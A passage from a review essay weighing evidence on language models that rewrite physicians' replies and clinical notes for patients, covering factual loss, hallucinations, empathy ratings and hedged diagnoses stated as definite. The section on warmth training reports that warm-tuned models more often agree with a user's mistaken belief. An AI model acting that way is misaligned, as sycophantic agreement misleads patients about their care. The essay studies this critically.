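Research on training models to be warm suggests a similar conclusion, though the mechanism seems different. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral-Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o) by training them further on a small set of real conversations. GPT-4o had rewritten the chatbot's answers in these conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their exact meaning.

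The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average over four sets of questions and by 8.6 points on medical exam questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Unlike Gemini in the Mayo experiment, they can't have made more errors simply by saying more, because their answers were shorter than the original models'.

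To check whether any extra training would have done the same harm, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth caused the harm. They trained three smaller models on similar conversations, once with the answers in their original tone and once with warm rewrites, and both versions got worse by similar amounts. On medical exam questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B went from 59% correct to 57% with the original tone and 56% with the warm one. They attribute the decline to the mismatch between long chats and short exam questions.

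The two results may be compatible. The models in the cold-style test had at least 32 billion parameters, while those of Shi and colleagues had 7 to 8 billion. Small models are more likely to lose abilities during any further training, and the smallest model Ibrahim and colleagues trained was the only one whose general knowledge declined. Training could therefore harm small models whatever the tone, while warmth could do additional harm to larger ones.

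Neither explanation applies directly to an editor like Mayo's, which was prompted but not given extra training. Ibrahim and colleagues found that prompting for warmth had weaker and less consistent effects than training. Shi and colleagues found that the effects depended on the model and the task. The same warmth prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's medical reasoning score from 0.434 to 0.217 but improved its arithmetic. With GPT-4o-mini, a general warmth prompt lowered the trivia score from 0.732 to 0.620, but a prompt for warmth towards feelings and directness about facts produced the best trivia score of all. This lends some support to the instruction in Mayo's refined prompt to express empathy through tone and not through medical content.

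An editor also has an easier task than these models because it is given the physician's answer. The finding about mistaken beliefs is the most worrying one for editing. Suppose the cyclist writes that he is miserable and assumes he can ride next week. The editor receives both his message and the surgeon's "No", and an instruction to be kind makes it more likely to agree with the patient. The Mayo experiment did not examine such messages separately.

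### Editing compared with generating

The paper's main evidence that editing is safer than writing comes from a further test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash produced three versions of each reply. Two were edits of the physician's text, one made with the refined prompt and one with the simple prompt. The model wrote the third from the patient's question alone. The fact check then compared each version with the physician's reply.

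| Version | Recall | Precision | F1 (all facts pooled) | F1 (average per reply) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited with the refined prompt | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Edited with the simple prompt | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Generated from the question | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

Luo and colleagues describe the generated replies as a catastrophic failure of factual grounding, but the score measures agreement with the physician's own reply, which only the editing model was given. A program that returned that reply unchanged would score a perfect 1.00. The generating model had to predict which of many reasonable replies this physician had written.

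Another doctor would probably have scored badly too. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another's and found that it saved only 24% of the editing, although the paper used a different metric. One surgeon might tell the cyclist to wait for his visit, and another might also recommend a stationary bike and warn him about numbness. The second reply would have low precision against the first, even if all its advice were good.

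The additional facts in a generated reply may even be an advantage. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, reports that evaluators often found models' answers more complete or helpful than physicians', especially for general medical questions. Guo and colleagues likewise report that raters often considered AI-generated replies at least as informative as clinicians' own. Luo and colleagues concede that the generated replies may be medically sound, but their score doesn't distinguish sound additions from dangerous ones.

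The scoring also can't detect a physician's mistake, because nobody checked whether the original replies were true. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* reported clinically relevant errors in physicians' answers as well as in ChatGPT's. Suppose the surgeon wrote "six-week visit" to a man whose appointment is at eight weeks. An edit that repeated the error would get full marks, while a generated reply that told him to confirm the date with the clinic would lose points for both recall and precision.

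The sample was also tiny, because the researchers used only the 14 of 163 messages that Gemini had classed as general questions. This was a fair test of the generating model in one way, since it had no access to the patients' records and these questions were not supposed to require them. But if those 14 replies were of average length, they contained only about 80 facts. The refined prompt raised recall from the simple prompt's 0.95 to 0.99, which would then be a difference of about three facts. When scores are averaged by reply, a single message can change the result by 0.07.

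The small sample matters most for the refined prompt, because the researchers report fact scores for it only with Gemini on these 14 messages. They don't report a second review by the urologists. It is therefore unknown whether the ten rules would have prevented Llama's unwanted follow-up recommendations.

Gemini's possible bias towards its own writing is less of a problem here than in the comparison between models, because Gemini wrote all three versions. Favouritism therefore can't explain the gap between 0.96 and 0.39. The gap is real, but it mostly reflects that Gemini had the answer when it wrote one version but not the other.

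### An experiment that asked experts about accuracy

In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison and added ratings from medical experts. Five models rewrote existing expert answers to be clearer and kinder: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mixtral and Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. Most also answered the same questions from scratch.

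GPT-5's rewrites of answers from US government health websites were closer in meaning to the originals than the answers it generated itself, averaging 0.92 compared with 0.79 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. As in the Mayo experiment, only the rewriting model had seen the original, which weakens the comparison. Barone and colleagues add that their measure doesn't detect errors such as a wrong dose.

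The expert ratings for the website answers are less favourable to editing.

| Model | Accuracy of its own answers | Accuracy of its rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 4.0 |

The experts rated the original answers 5.0 for accuracy, so no model improved on them, and four of the five made them less accurate. No model's rewrites scored higher than the answers it had written from scratch, although they should have if the grounding claim held for questions like these. This evidence is weak because the reported spread of the scores is what two ratings, one of 3 and one of 5, would produce, so a full point of difference may be one expert's opinion. Patients, however, rated the rewrites well above the originals for trust.

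### Which replies seemed kindest

Luo and colleagues also report that generated replies ranked highest for empathy, followed by simple edits, refined edits and the physicians' own replies. They present this as the reverse of the ranking for factual accuracy, with each restriction on the model making replies more accurate but less empathetic.

The physician's reply is last in this ranking according to both models that acted as judges. They preferred the refined edit to it in more than 90% of pairs, whichever model had done the editing. The order of the other three versions depends on the editor and the judge. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the first version, then the percentage in which it preferred the second. Most of the remaining pairs were ties.

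| Model that wrote the replies | Generated or simple edit, Qwen3 as judge | Generated or simple edit, Llama as judge | Simple or refined edit, Qwen3 as judge | Simple or refined edit, Llama as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 / 6.1 | 90.8 / 7.9 | 17.2 / 27.6 | 65.0 / 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 27.0 / 27.0 | 67.5 / 32.5 | 63.4 / 8.7 | 95.7 / 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 6.7 / 54.0 | 74.9 / 25.1 | 17.8 / 24.5 | 75.4 / 23.9 |
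| Qwen3-14B | 11.0 / 52.1 | 40.5 / 58.9 | 55.8 / 2.5 | 96.9 / 2.5 |

The first number is larger, as the claimed order requires, in 10 of the 16 cells. It is smaller in five and tied in one. With Qwen3 as judge, which Luo and colleagues consider better calibrated, the claimed order appears in only three of eight cells. Their ranking comes from Gemini's versions of the 14 general questions, where both judges produced that order.

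The exceptions favor write-then-edit. When Gemini edited all 163 replies, Qwen3 rated the refined version slightly kinder than the simple one on balance and rated more than half the pairs equal. The ten rules may therefore reduce warmth little or not at all with a capable model. The generated replies' advantage in empathy also looks less certain, since the Qwen3 judge rated Mistral's and Qwen3-14B's edits of physicians' replies kinder than the replies those models wrote themselves.

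Editing occasionally made a reply colder. Some physicians had written warm, personal messages, and the editor removed details such as a reference to an earlier conversation. If a surgeon had asked how a patient's cycling club was doing, the fact check would not flag the loss of that question, which contains no medical fact, even though the patient might miss it more than anything else in the message.

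### The best case for the editor

Luo and colleagues have a good answer to some of these objections. Most portal questions are unlike the 14 in their comparison, and Gemini classed the other 149 as needing the patient's own record. A model given only the question doesn't have the pathologist's findings or a description of how the wound looked last week. It can give general advice or decline to answer, as Gemini 2.5 Pro often did when Barone and colleagues gave it questions without clinical context. The same model could rewrite an expert's answer without difficulty, because the physician has already looked up the facts and decided which ones matter.

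Agreement with the physician's text is also a more reasonable standard for these messages. Two surgeons could set different dates for a return to cycling and both be right, but the patient should follow the surgeon who operated on him. A generated reply with a different date would be wrong to send, even if that date were sensible.

The researchers did not run the comparison on those 149 messages. A model given only the question would probably have done even worse on them, but hospitals can give a drafting model parts of the record. Some of what the surgeon knows, such as how difficult the operation was or what the patient said as he left, may not be in the record. In draft-then-review, the surgeon can still add this information, unless a fluent draft makes the reply look finished.

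The experiment shows that a 2025 model with a one-sentence instruction could make physicians' replies warmer, as rated by other models, while keeping more than 90% of their facts, and that weaker models could not. It also gives some reason to think that stricter instructions would do better. To test the grounding claim, researchers would have to give a drafting model the patient's record and have clinicians check both its drafts and the edited replies against that record. The comparison supports Luo and colleagues' claim that generated replies are unsuitable for use without a physician's review, but not their stronger conclusion that editing is "fundamentally superior" to generating replies from scratch for clinical use. The supported claim counts against autonomous replies, but not against draft-then-review, which already includes a physician's review.

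## Rewriting peer-support replies and clinical notes

The Mayo editor returns a whole new reply, which the physician has to check against the original. HAILEY, an earlier system, suggested changes one sentence at a time, and the writer accepted or refused each one. Sharma, Lin and colleagues tested HAILEY in a randomised trial, reported in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023). The writers were users of TalkLife, an online platform where people with mental health problems support one another, and most had no training in peer support.

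### Suggestions the writer can refuse

When a TalkLife user was answering someone's post, a pop-up above the text box offered help from HAILEY. Clicking it brought up suggested edits with buttons marked "Insert", which added a new sentence to the reply, or "Replace", which swapped an existing sentence for a warmer one. In the published example, someone writes that their job is getting more stressful every day, and the user answers, "Don't worry! I'm there for you." HAILEY suggests replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" The user could click either button, edit the result, ask for other suggestions or ignore them.

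Any sentence the user left alone stayed as written. An insertion can't delete anything, and a replacement can remove only the sentence it replaces. A full rewrite can drop or change any instruction without the writer's agreement.

This design would suit the surgeon's one-line reply to the cyclist. The model could suggest adding "I know how much you miss riding" before it, and the surgeon could accept that sentence and reject another about padded shorts. The patient would still receive "No cycling until the six-week visit" as the surgeon typed it. Checking should also be easier, because each addition appears separately with a button beside it. However, two suggestions per message would mean sixty decisions over thirty messages, and a tired surgeon might accept every suggestion.

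Even with the buttons, the model can propose new content, such as advice the user had not given ("Have you tried talking to your boss?"). HAILEY also made suggestions when the text box was empty, and anyone who clicked then started from the model's words, as in draft-then-review. A hospital that wanted clinicians to decide independently would have to switch the suggestions off until the clinician had written something.

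The suggestions came from PARTNER, a model the researchers adapted from GPT-2. Its training rewarded empathy, fluency, coherence, variety and relevance to the post. The training had no separate reward for preserving facts, an omission that matters less in a message of support than in a reply about wound care.

### What the HAILEY trial found

Sharma and colleagues recruited 300 TalkLife users in 2021 and randomly assigned 139 to write with HAILEY and 161 to write without it. Each participant answered ten old TalkLife posts. The researchers ran the trial outside the platform and filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm, so nobody in distress was waiting for a reply. Both groups first received brief training in empathy, so the trial measured what HAILEY's suggestions added to that training.

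Other TalkLife users then compared pairs of replies to the same post. They rated the reply written with HAILEY more empathetic in 46.9% of pairs, the unaided reply more empathetic in 37.4%, and the two equal in the rest. An automatic empathy score, which runs from 0 to 6, averaged 1.77 with HAILEY and 1.48 without it. The trial's headline figure, a 19.6% increase in empathy, comes from this difference of only 0.29 points. The researchers had also used that scale for PARTNER, so the model may have learned phrases that score well. The human comparisons are better evidence and suggest a modest gain.

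The gain was larger for people who found it hard to give support. Among the 91 participants who reported difficulty, the average score was 1.25 without HAILEY and 1.74 with it, an increase of 38.9%. For the others it was 1.60 and 1.79, an increase of 11.9%, so the two groups scored almost the same with HAILEY. Participants reported difficulty only after the task, and HAILEY may have affected who found it difficult. But the pattern was similar among people who had said beforehand that they had no experience of peer support. Their scores were 33.7% higher with HAILEY. If the same holds for physicians, an editor would most help those who write the curtest replies.

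Sharma and colleagues also conclude that participants did not rely on HAILEY excessively. Of the 139 people who had access to it, they could classify the behaviour of 116. Only three of those 116 consulted HAILEY for every post and always used its suggestions, while 26 never consulted it. Most of the others inserted suggestions directly into their replies, and some put the ideas into their own words.

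Participants' rare use of the tool doesn't mean they used it carefully. The researchers did not plant bad suggestions to test for automation bias. The nearest evidence is that participants used a button for reporting inappropriate or unsafe suggestions in 2.9% of their 1,939 requests for help. One reported suggestion was "It's a bad face". Participants evidently noticed some bad suggestions, but we can't tell from these reports how many they missed.

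Participants also complained that HAILEY assumed they had been through the same thing as the person they were answering. A model editing a doctor's reply could make the same mistake. For example, it might add "I remember how hard my own recovery was" when the surgeon had never had the operation. A check like Mayo's could easily miss this false statement because it contains no medical fact about the patient.

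The researchers tried a more hands-off design with 30 participants, who could request an empathy score for their reply but got no suggested wording. Human and automatic ratings of these replies conflicted, and participants found the score harder to act on than the suggestions. A curt surgeon told that a reply scores 1 out of 6 would keep control of every word, but might not write a kinder reply.

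HAILEY's interface is still relevant, but the quality of its suggestions is not, because GPT-2 was far weaker than any model a hospital would use in December 2026. The low reliance on suggestions may not last with better models, since people have less reason to refuse suggestions that are nearly always good.

### Rewriting notes for patients

Sentence-by-sentence suggestions are less practical when almost every sentence needs changing, as in the notes that doctors write for one another. Patients can increasingly read these notes online. US law has required free access since 2021, and family doctors in England have had to offer it since late 2023. *Generative Language Models and Open Notes* (Blease, Torous and colleagues, 2024) cites a US survey in which 22% of physicians thought their notes had become less valuable to other clinicians since patients gained access. The paper proposes that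 a language model help write versions for patients, under a clinician's supervision.

Rewriting a clinical note for a patient is harder than making a portal reply kinder, because the model has to expand abbreviations, explain diagnoses and decide what the patient needs to know. Error rates from note rewriting may therefore overstate how often a model makes errors when it edits a physician's reply. However, the original note stays in the record, where the patient can look up anything the new version leaves out, while a patient who receives an edited portal reply sees only the edited version.

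Kharko, McMillan and colleagues (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence writing open notes*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three fictitious notes by a British general practitioner, about type 2 diabetes, depression and suspected bowel cancer. In a one-sentence prompt, they asked for an understandable and empathetic note for the patient. The models wrote much more than the doctor had; the diabetes note, for example, grew from 122 words to 488 with GPT-3.5 and 373 with GPT-4. The new versions contained far more expressions of empathy but were harder to read by the standard formulas. Those formulas count only the lengths of words and sentences, so a terse note full of unexplained abbreviations scores as easier to read than it is.

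Six GPs judged whether they would use the rewritten notes unchanged. None would have used GPT-3.5's diabetes note, but three would have used GPT-4's. All six accepted GPT-4's other two notes. One GP complained that a rewritten note left out the whole physical examination, and another saw the missing findings as a legal risk. The models also added strong advice to lose weight, which the original notes had not even implied.

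A less obvious addition was the invitation to "reach out" with any questions. One GP objected that this would create unrealistic expectations in English general practice. The phrase is a polite way to end a letter, but a patient may take it as an offer of appointments that the practice doesn't have.

The exact ratings matter little now because they come from three invented notes and two models from 2023. A study at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, used a better prompt and showed that the increase in reading difficulty was not an inherent limit of GPT-4.

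### Omissions at NYU Langone

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* by Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024), doctors and engineers spent six weeks refining a prompt through hundreds of versions. With the final prompt, GPT-4 rewrote 50 real discharge summaries, which describe a hospital stay and its results. The average length fell from 1,520 words to 338, and the reading level from eleventh grade to sixth. On a standard scale of how understandable patient materials are, the average score rose from 13% to 81%.

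Two resident physicians compared each new version with the original, for a total of 100 reviews. They rated the new version completely accurate in 54 reviews and raised a possible safety concern in 18. In the 46 reviews where they found an inaccuracy, they described an omission in 24, a hallucination in 4 and some other problem in 18. One hallucination gave chest pain as the reason for admission, although the original did not mention it. In another case, GPT-4 wrote that a patient had received "water pills for heart problems". This could suggest that the patient's heart had been failing, when the hospital had only restarted their usual medicines.

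Omissions were so common partly because the prompt asked for a single page, which meant cutting three-quarters of the text. Of the 43 reviews of patients who had had surgery or another procedure, 17 omitted a procedure or described it incompletely. A newer model might choose better what to cut, but it would still have to leave out some information to fit on one page.

Zaretsky and colleagues worry more about hallucinations than omissions because patients can also read the original summary. That reasoning doesn't apply to a portal reply, because if the editor drops "Call us if you see any blood in your urine", the patient has no other version to consult.

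The residents' disagreements may be more important than the error rate. The two reviewers of a summary agreed on whether it was completely accurate only 48% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. Given the 54 favourable reviews, this means only 14 of the 50 summaries satisfied both reviewers. The residents were looking for errors and could compare each summary with the original, so their disagreement counts against the checking claim. But that claim assumes that people are checking text they wrote, and the residents had not written the summaries.

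### Whole texts or smaller pieces

A model can also rewrite a long document in parts. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 20 German cardiology summaries, entering either the whole text at once or its four sections one after another in the same chat. Twelve doctors rated the results and agreed that the new version was complete in 78% of ratings for the whole-text method and 92% for the section method. Missing medicine doses, perhaps the most dangerous error, occurred only with the whole-text method.

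However, the section method's versions were about three times as long as the originals, and the doctors considered them correct slightly less often (80% of ratings, compared with 85%). With so few summaries, none of these differences in ratings was statistically significant. Neither method prevented small changes with large consequences. One doctor objected that "2 vessels WERE blocked, not ARE blocked," because the model had turned an old diagnosis into a current one.

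In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) found a similar trade-off, using a fact check much like Mayo's. They had small models rephrase US hospital notes, either whole or in chunks of about 150 words, to produce clean text for research, not letters for patients. The table shows results for a sample of notes longer than 2,000 words.

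| Model | Method | Original facts lost | Unsupported facts in the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Whole note | 69% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | In chunks | 21% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | Whole note | 28% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | In chunks | 22% | 6% |

When Llama rephrased a long note in one go, it lost more than two-thirds of the facts. Rephrasing the note in chunks prevented most of that loss, but the model invented more because it had to guess at the parts it couldn't see. The most common error was misunderstanding the clinical context. The models also misread shorthand, for example mistaking a blood pressure for a breathing rate, and made up names and dates where the hospital had removed them.

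These models were small and already old when the paper appeared, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The trade-off is more useful because it helps to explain the Mayo results. A portal reply of 66 words is shorter than any one of these chunks, so an editor has little to omit and much more room to add. All four Mayo editors added more facts than they lost. For replies this short, a button that lets the surgeon reject an addition addresses the more common error.

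### The newest evidence

The largest body of evidence concerns radiology reports, the written findings from scans. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports. Of these studies, 35 used OpenAI's GPT models, sometimes alongside other companies' models. Patients and other lay readers rated their understanding of the simplified reports at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.16 for the originals. The error rate was 7.2% across 13 studies.

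That is much lower than the share of NYU reviews that found an inaccuracy, but the studies counted errors differently, and radiology reports tend to be more concise and standardised than discharge summaries. The rate of clinically significant errors was 0.9%, which is encouraging but based on only two studies. Even at that rate, a doctor who had thirty texts rewritten every day would get such an error about once every four days.

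Ratings of understanding can mislead, because a reader may feel confident about a text that omits the difficult part. In *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) therefore tested what readers learned. Forty-eight actors trained to play patients read an ordinary discharge letter and GPT-4's version of it, in random order, and answered open questions about medicines, appointments and warning signs. They fully stated 45.7% of the important points after reading GPT-4's letter and 38.5% after the ordinary one. The improvement was greatest for medicines.

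However, GPT-4 left 5 of the 72 important points out of its letters, and the researchers excluded those points from the results for both versions, which removed the cases where the ordinary letter was bound to do better. If readers had understood these five points in the ordinary letter as often as the others, including them would have cut GPT-4's advantage from about seven percentage points to four. *What's Going On With Me*, the group's earlier paper on converting these letters, reported 11 missing points. That figure is hard to reconcile with the later count and would make the advantage smaller still.

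Rewriting also improved understanding in other experiments. In *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 553 adults read two original discharge notes and two that GPT-4 had rewritten in plain language. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries*, participants scored 1.2 points higher on four multiple-choice questions after reading the plain versions. People who knew less about health benefited most. But nearly half of those who enrolled dropped out, and the dropouts were more likely to lack a bachelor's degree.

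In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, researchers in Italy gave 341 adults either a conventional letter or a GPT-4 letter the researchers had optimised for accessibility. The median comprehension score was 4 with the GPT-4 letter and 2 with the conventional one. Medical and nursing students, who should need less help, scored 4 and 3 respectively.

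These experiments used one or a few letters that the researchers had prepared in advance. They are good evidence that plain language helps readers, a finding that newer models are unlikely to change. But a hospital can't use them to estimate how often a model will make a mistake across thousands of letters. The experiments also used GPT-4, which was several generations old when the 2026 papers appeared.

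Trials with real patients have started. The registry entry *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries* lists a completed trial at NYU Langone in which patients received AI-generated instructions in addition to the usual documents. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) sets out plans for two randomised neurosurgery trials in Dresden, in which patients will read a plain-language version of their medical documents before they talk to the doctor. The plan calls for a language model to produce this version and for medical validation of it, so any benefit will come from the two combined, and a hospital that wants the same result will have to pay for both.

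## How rewriting changes certainty and meaning

An editor can keep every fact in a reply and still mislead the patient by changing how sure a statement sounds. Suppose the cyclist asks about his scar and the surgeon types, "The redness around your incision may be normal healing, so call us if it spreads." The editor changes this to, "I know this is worrying, but the redness around your incision is normal healing, so call us if it spreads." The surgeon had left open the possibility of an infection, but the edited reply rules it out. If the man develops a fever while the redness stays where it was, he has less reason to call.

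This is certainty distortion, a change in how sure a statement sounds. A fact check like Mayo's would catch it only if the checking model flagged "is" as unsupported by "may be". Several experiments published in 2026 measured such changes directly, two of them using clinical text.

### Radiology sentences

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 800 sentences from the findings sections of chest X-ray reports. They chose half of these for containing an expression of uncertainty, such as "suggests" or "compatible with". They had five models rewrite each sentence under two prompts. In one, they asked only for a one-sentence paraphrase. In the other, they asked for simpler language and told the model to preserve all clinical information, add no interpretations and leave out nothing medically important.

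GPT-5.4 mini then compared each new sentence with the original, without labels showing which was which, and judged which sounded more certain. The model compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a pair as unchanged if the model chose a different sentence each time.

| Model | Paraphrases with changed certainty | Simplified sentences with changed certainty | More certain, both tasks | Less certain, both tasks |
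|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.8% | 12.5% | 14% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.1% | 20.1% | 16% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.3% | 26.8% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.1% | 18.2% | 16% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.3% | 26.0% | 12% | 20% |

Four of the five models made sentences more certain at least one and a half times as often as they made them less certain. Llama more often made them less certain than more certain. In one example, "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size." The rewrite dropped the hedge "appears" and the detail that the heart was at the upper limit of normal. The new sentence is much easier to read and probably harmless, but a similar change to a sentence about possible pneumonia might do harm.

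Some of the measured changes are small enough that readers would disagree about them. When 129 people compared 240 pairs of science sentences, their agreement was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini matched the group's average opinion better than a typical member did, so it is a reasonable judge of a quality that people often rate differently. But it may also report differences that don't exist. In an early test with a similar prompt, it reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that the researchers had built to be equally certain, and it rated the new version more certain in nine of those 13. The lowest rates in the table may therefore be mostly noise, and the shift towards certainty may be a little weaker than it looks.

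Larger models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the radiology sentences it paraphrased, only slightly fewer than the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 changed 19.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini did best at 11.1%. GPT-5.4 mini was also the judge, which could have biased the result, but an older classifier of a different design ranked the GPT models in the same order. Stronger models had appeared by December 2026, and nobody has shown whether they still change certainty when they paraphrase.

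How a hospital sets up an editor can affect how much it distorts replies. Belem and colleagues found 9% to 20% more distortion across the models when software made them always choose the most probable next word. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, with each paraphrase made from the previous one. If a surgeon clicks "make it warmer" several times, the editor should therefore work from the original reply each time rather than from its last edit.

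Instructions help somewhat to preserve certainty. For four of the five models, simplifying a sentence changed its certainty less often than paraphrasing it did, perhaps because the simplifying prompt was stricter about preserving information. The researchers tested specific warnings only on science sentences, telling the models to preserve the meaning and degree of certainty and not to hallucinate. Average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for sentences rewritten as newspaper copy. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, which makes the errors less biased on average but doesn't help a patient whose own reply is wrong.

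The rates were much lower when the models rewrote 800 complete findings sections. Of the sentences that could be matched with the original, 2.0% (GPT-5.4 nano) to 5.0% (Qwen3 8B) changed in certainty. These reports probably contain a larger share of plain observations than the selected sentences do. The method used for whole reports is also less well tested, and the researchers call the result initial evidence. At those rates, if a surgeon used a model to edit 30 replies of five sentences each, three to eight sentences would come back more or less certain than the surgeon intended.

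### Diagnoses in hospital notes

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, followed individual diagnoses through longer texts. They collected 1,200 documents, averaging 572 words, from discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A program then found 9,184 places where a phrase showed how sure the writer was about a condition, such as "possible" before "pneumonia". It sorted the phrases into five levels:

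- The condition is absent ("no evidence of").
- It is probable ("likely").
- It is possible ("may represent").
- The question is unresolved ("unclear").
- The condition is only something to test for ("rule out").

Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 of these pairs and found 82% correct.

Three models rewrote every document for patients and summarised it for the next clinician. The basic prompt for the patient version specified plain language "without changing its meaning" and a calm, supportive tone. A guarded prompt added several rules, including "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements." The table shows the patient versions.

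| Model | Prompt | Conditions still mentioned | Same certainty, among those mentioned | Stated as definite, among those mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Basic | 33% | 34% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Guarded | 37% | 43% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Basic | 47% | 39% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Guarded | 48% | 46% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Basic | 48% | 38% | 43% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Guarded | 51% | 48% | 34% |

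The models rarely added doubt, doing so for no more than about 2% of the conditions they mentioned. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most faithful editor in the Mayo experiment, stated 37% of them as definite even when the prompt told it not to.

The figures probably overstate the problem, though. About 35% of the original phrases say that a condition is absent, so they contain no hedge to lose. Du and colleagues explain how they found each condition in the new text but not how they graded the words around it. If they relied on their list of clinical phrases, they could have counted a plain sentence such as "You don't have pneumonia" as a lost phrase, because the list contains "no" and "negative for" but not "don't have". An everyday description of a condition could also look like an omission. The published categories also don't account for 12% to 16% of the conditions in the patient versions.

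The gain from the guarded prompt is also hard to interpret. The prompt ends with an instruction to keep the tone "professional and neutral", which contradicts the earlier request for a supportive tone. Part of the improvement may come from making the replies less warm, which an editor meant to add warmth can't do.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both experiments. It changed the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences it simplified, but stated 45% of the diagnoses it kept in patient versions as definite. Part of this gap arises because the researchers also counted radiology sentences without a selected hedge, which made up half of the total. When the original radiology sentence was uncertain, the models made it more certain in 25% to 30% of cases. Roughly one in four is therefore a more defensible estimate than two in five of how often models make hedged clinical statements more certain,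 at least for models of this generation without special instructions.

This seriously weakens the grounding claim, because a source text that stops an editor from inventing a diagnosis may not stop it from stating a possible diagnosis as definite. However, a model that drafts replies from the patient's record has to condense notes full of the same hedges. In the summaries for clinicians, the task closest to drafting, the models with the basic prompt stated 38% to 42% of the conditions they kept as definite, about the same share as in the patient versions. The added certainty is therefore evidence against the idea that editing is safe, but it isn't a reason to prefer drafting.

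The researchers also scored each text with BERTScore, a standard measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. With Gemini, the guarded prompt raised the score for patient versions only from 82.2 to 83.9, while the share of conditions with the right certainty rose from 39% to 46%. A hospital manager who looked only at BERTScore would think Gemini edited well in both cases, and could easily overlook the errors in certainty.

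Gemini can often recognise a hedge when that is its only task. When researchers asked it to rate how certain the writer was about a condition in 500 short passages, it chose the right level 78.4% of the time. It was least accurate on statements that something was possible, which is the level that matters in the sentence about the red incision. Gemini recognises hedges better than it keeps them, which is a reason to run a separate check after the edit instead of only adding another rule to the editing prompt.

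Neither experiment asked a model to comfort a worried patient, though Du and colleagues came close. "May be" is unsettling to read, so an instruction to be more empathetic could make a model even more likely to replace it.

### Essays and repeated edits

The broadest evidence that models change meaning when they edit comes from texts less like a portal reply. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021 and revised after an expert commented on each first draft. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same first drafts using the same comments, with instructions ranging from expanding the essay to making only minimal or grammatical changes.

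The researchers plotted each essay as a point on a map, with texts of similar meaning close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many different directions. The models moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, even when asked to make minimal edits.

One student argued that since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". Told to fix only the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also deleted "perhaps" and kept the conclusion that America is not ready, which no longer followed. If a model did this to a surgeon's comparison of two treatments, the reply would still name both and recommend the same one, but the reasoning would favor the other.

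Applying the overall result to a 66-word reply would be wrong. The expert comments gave the model reason to change the substance even when the instruction did not. An opinion essay also has an argument that a model can change, while "No cycling until the six-week visit" has almost none. Positions on the map depend on word choice as well as meaning, so some of the movement may be a change of style.

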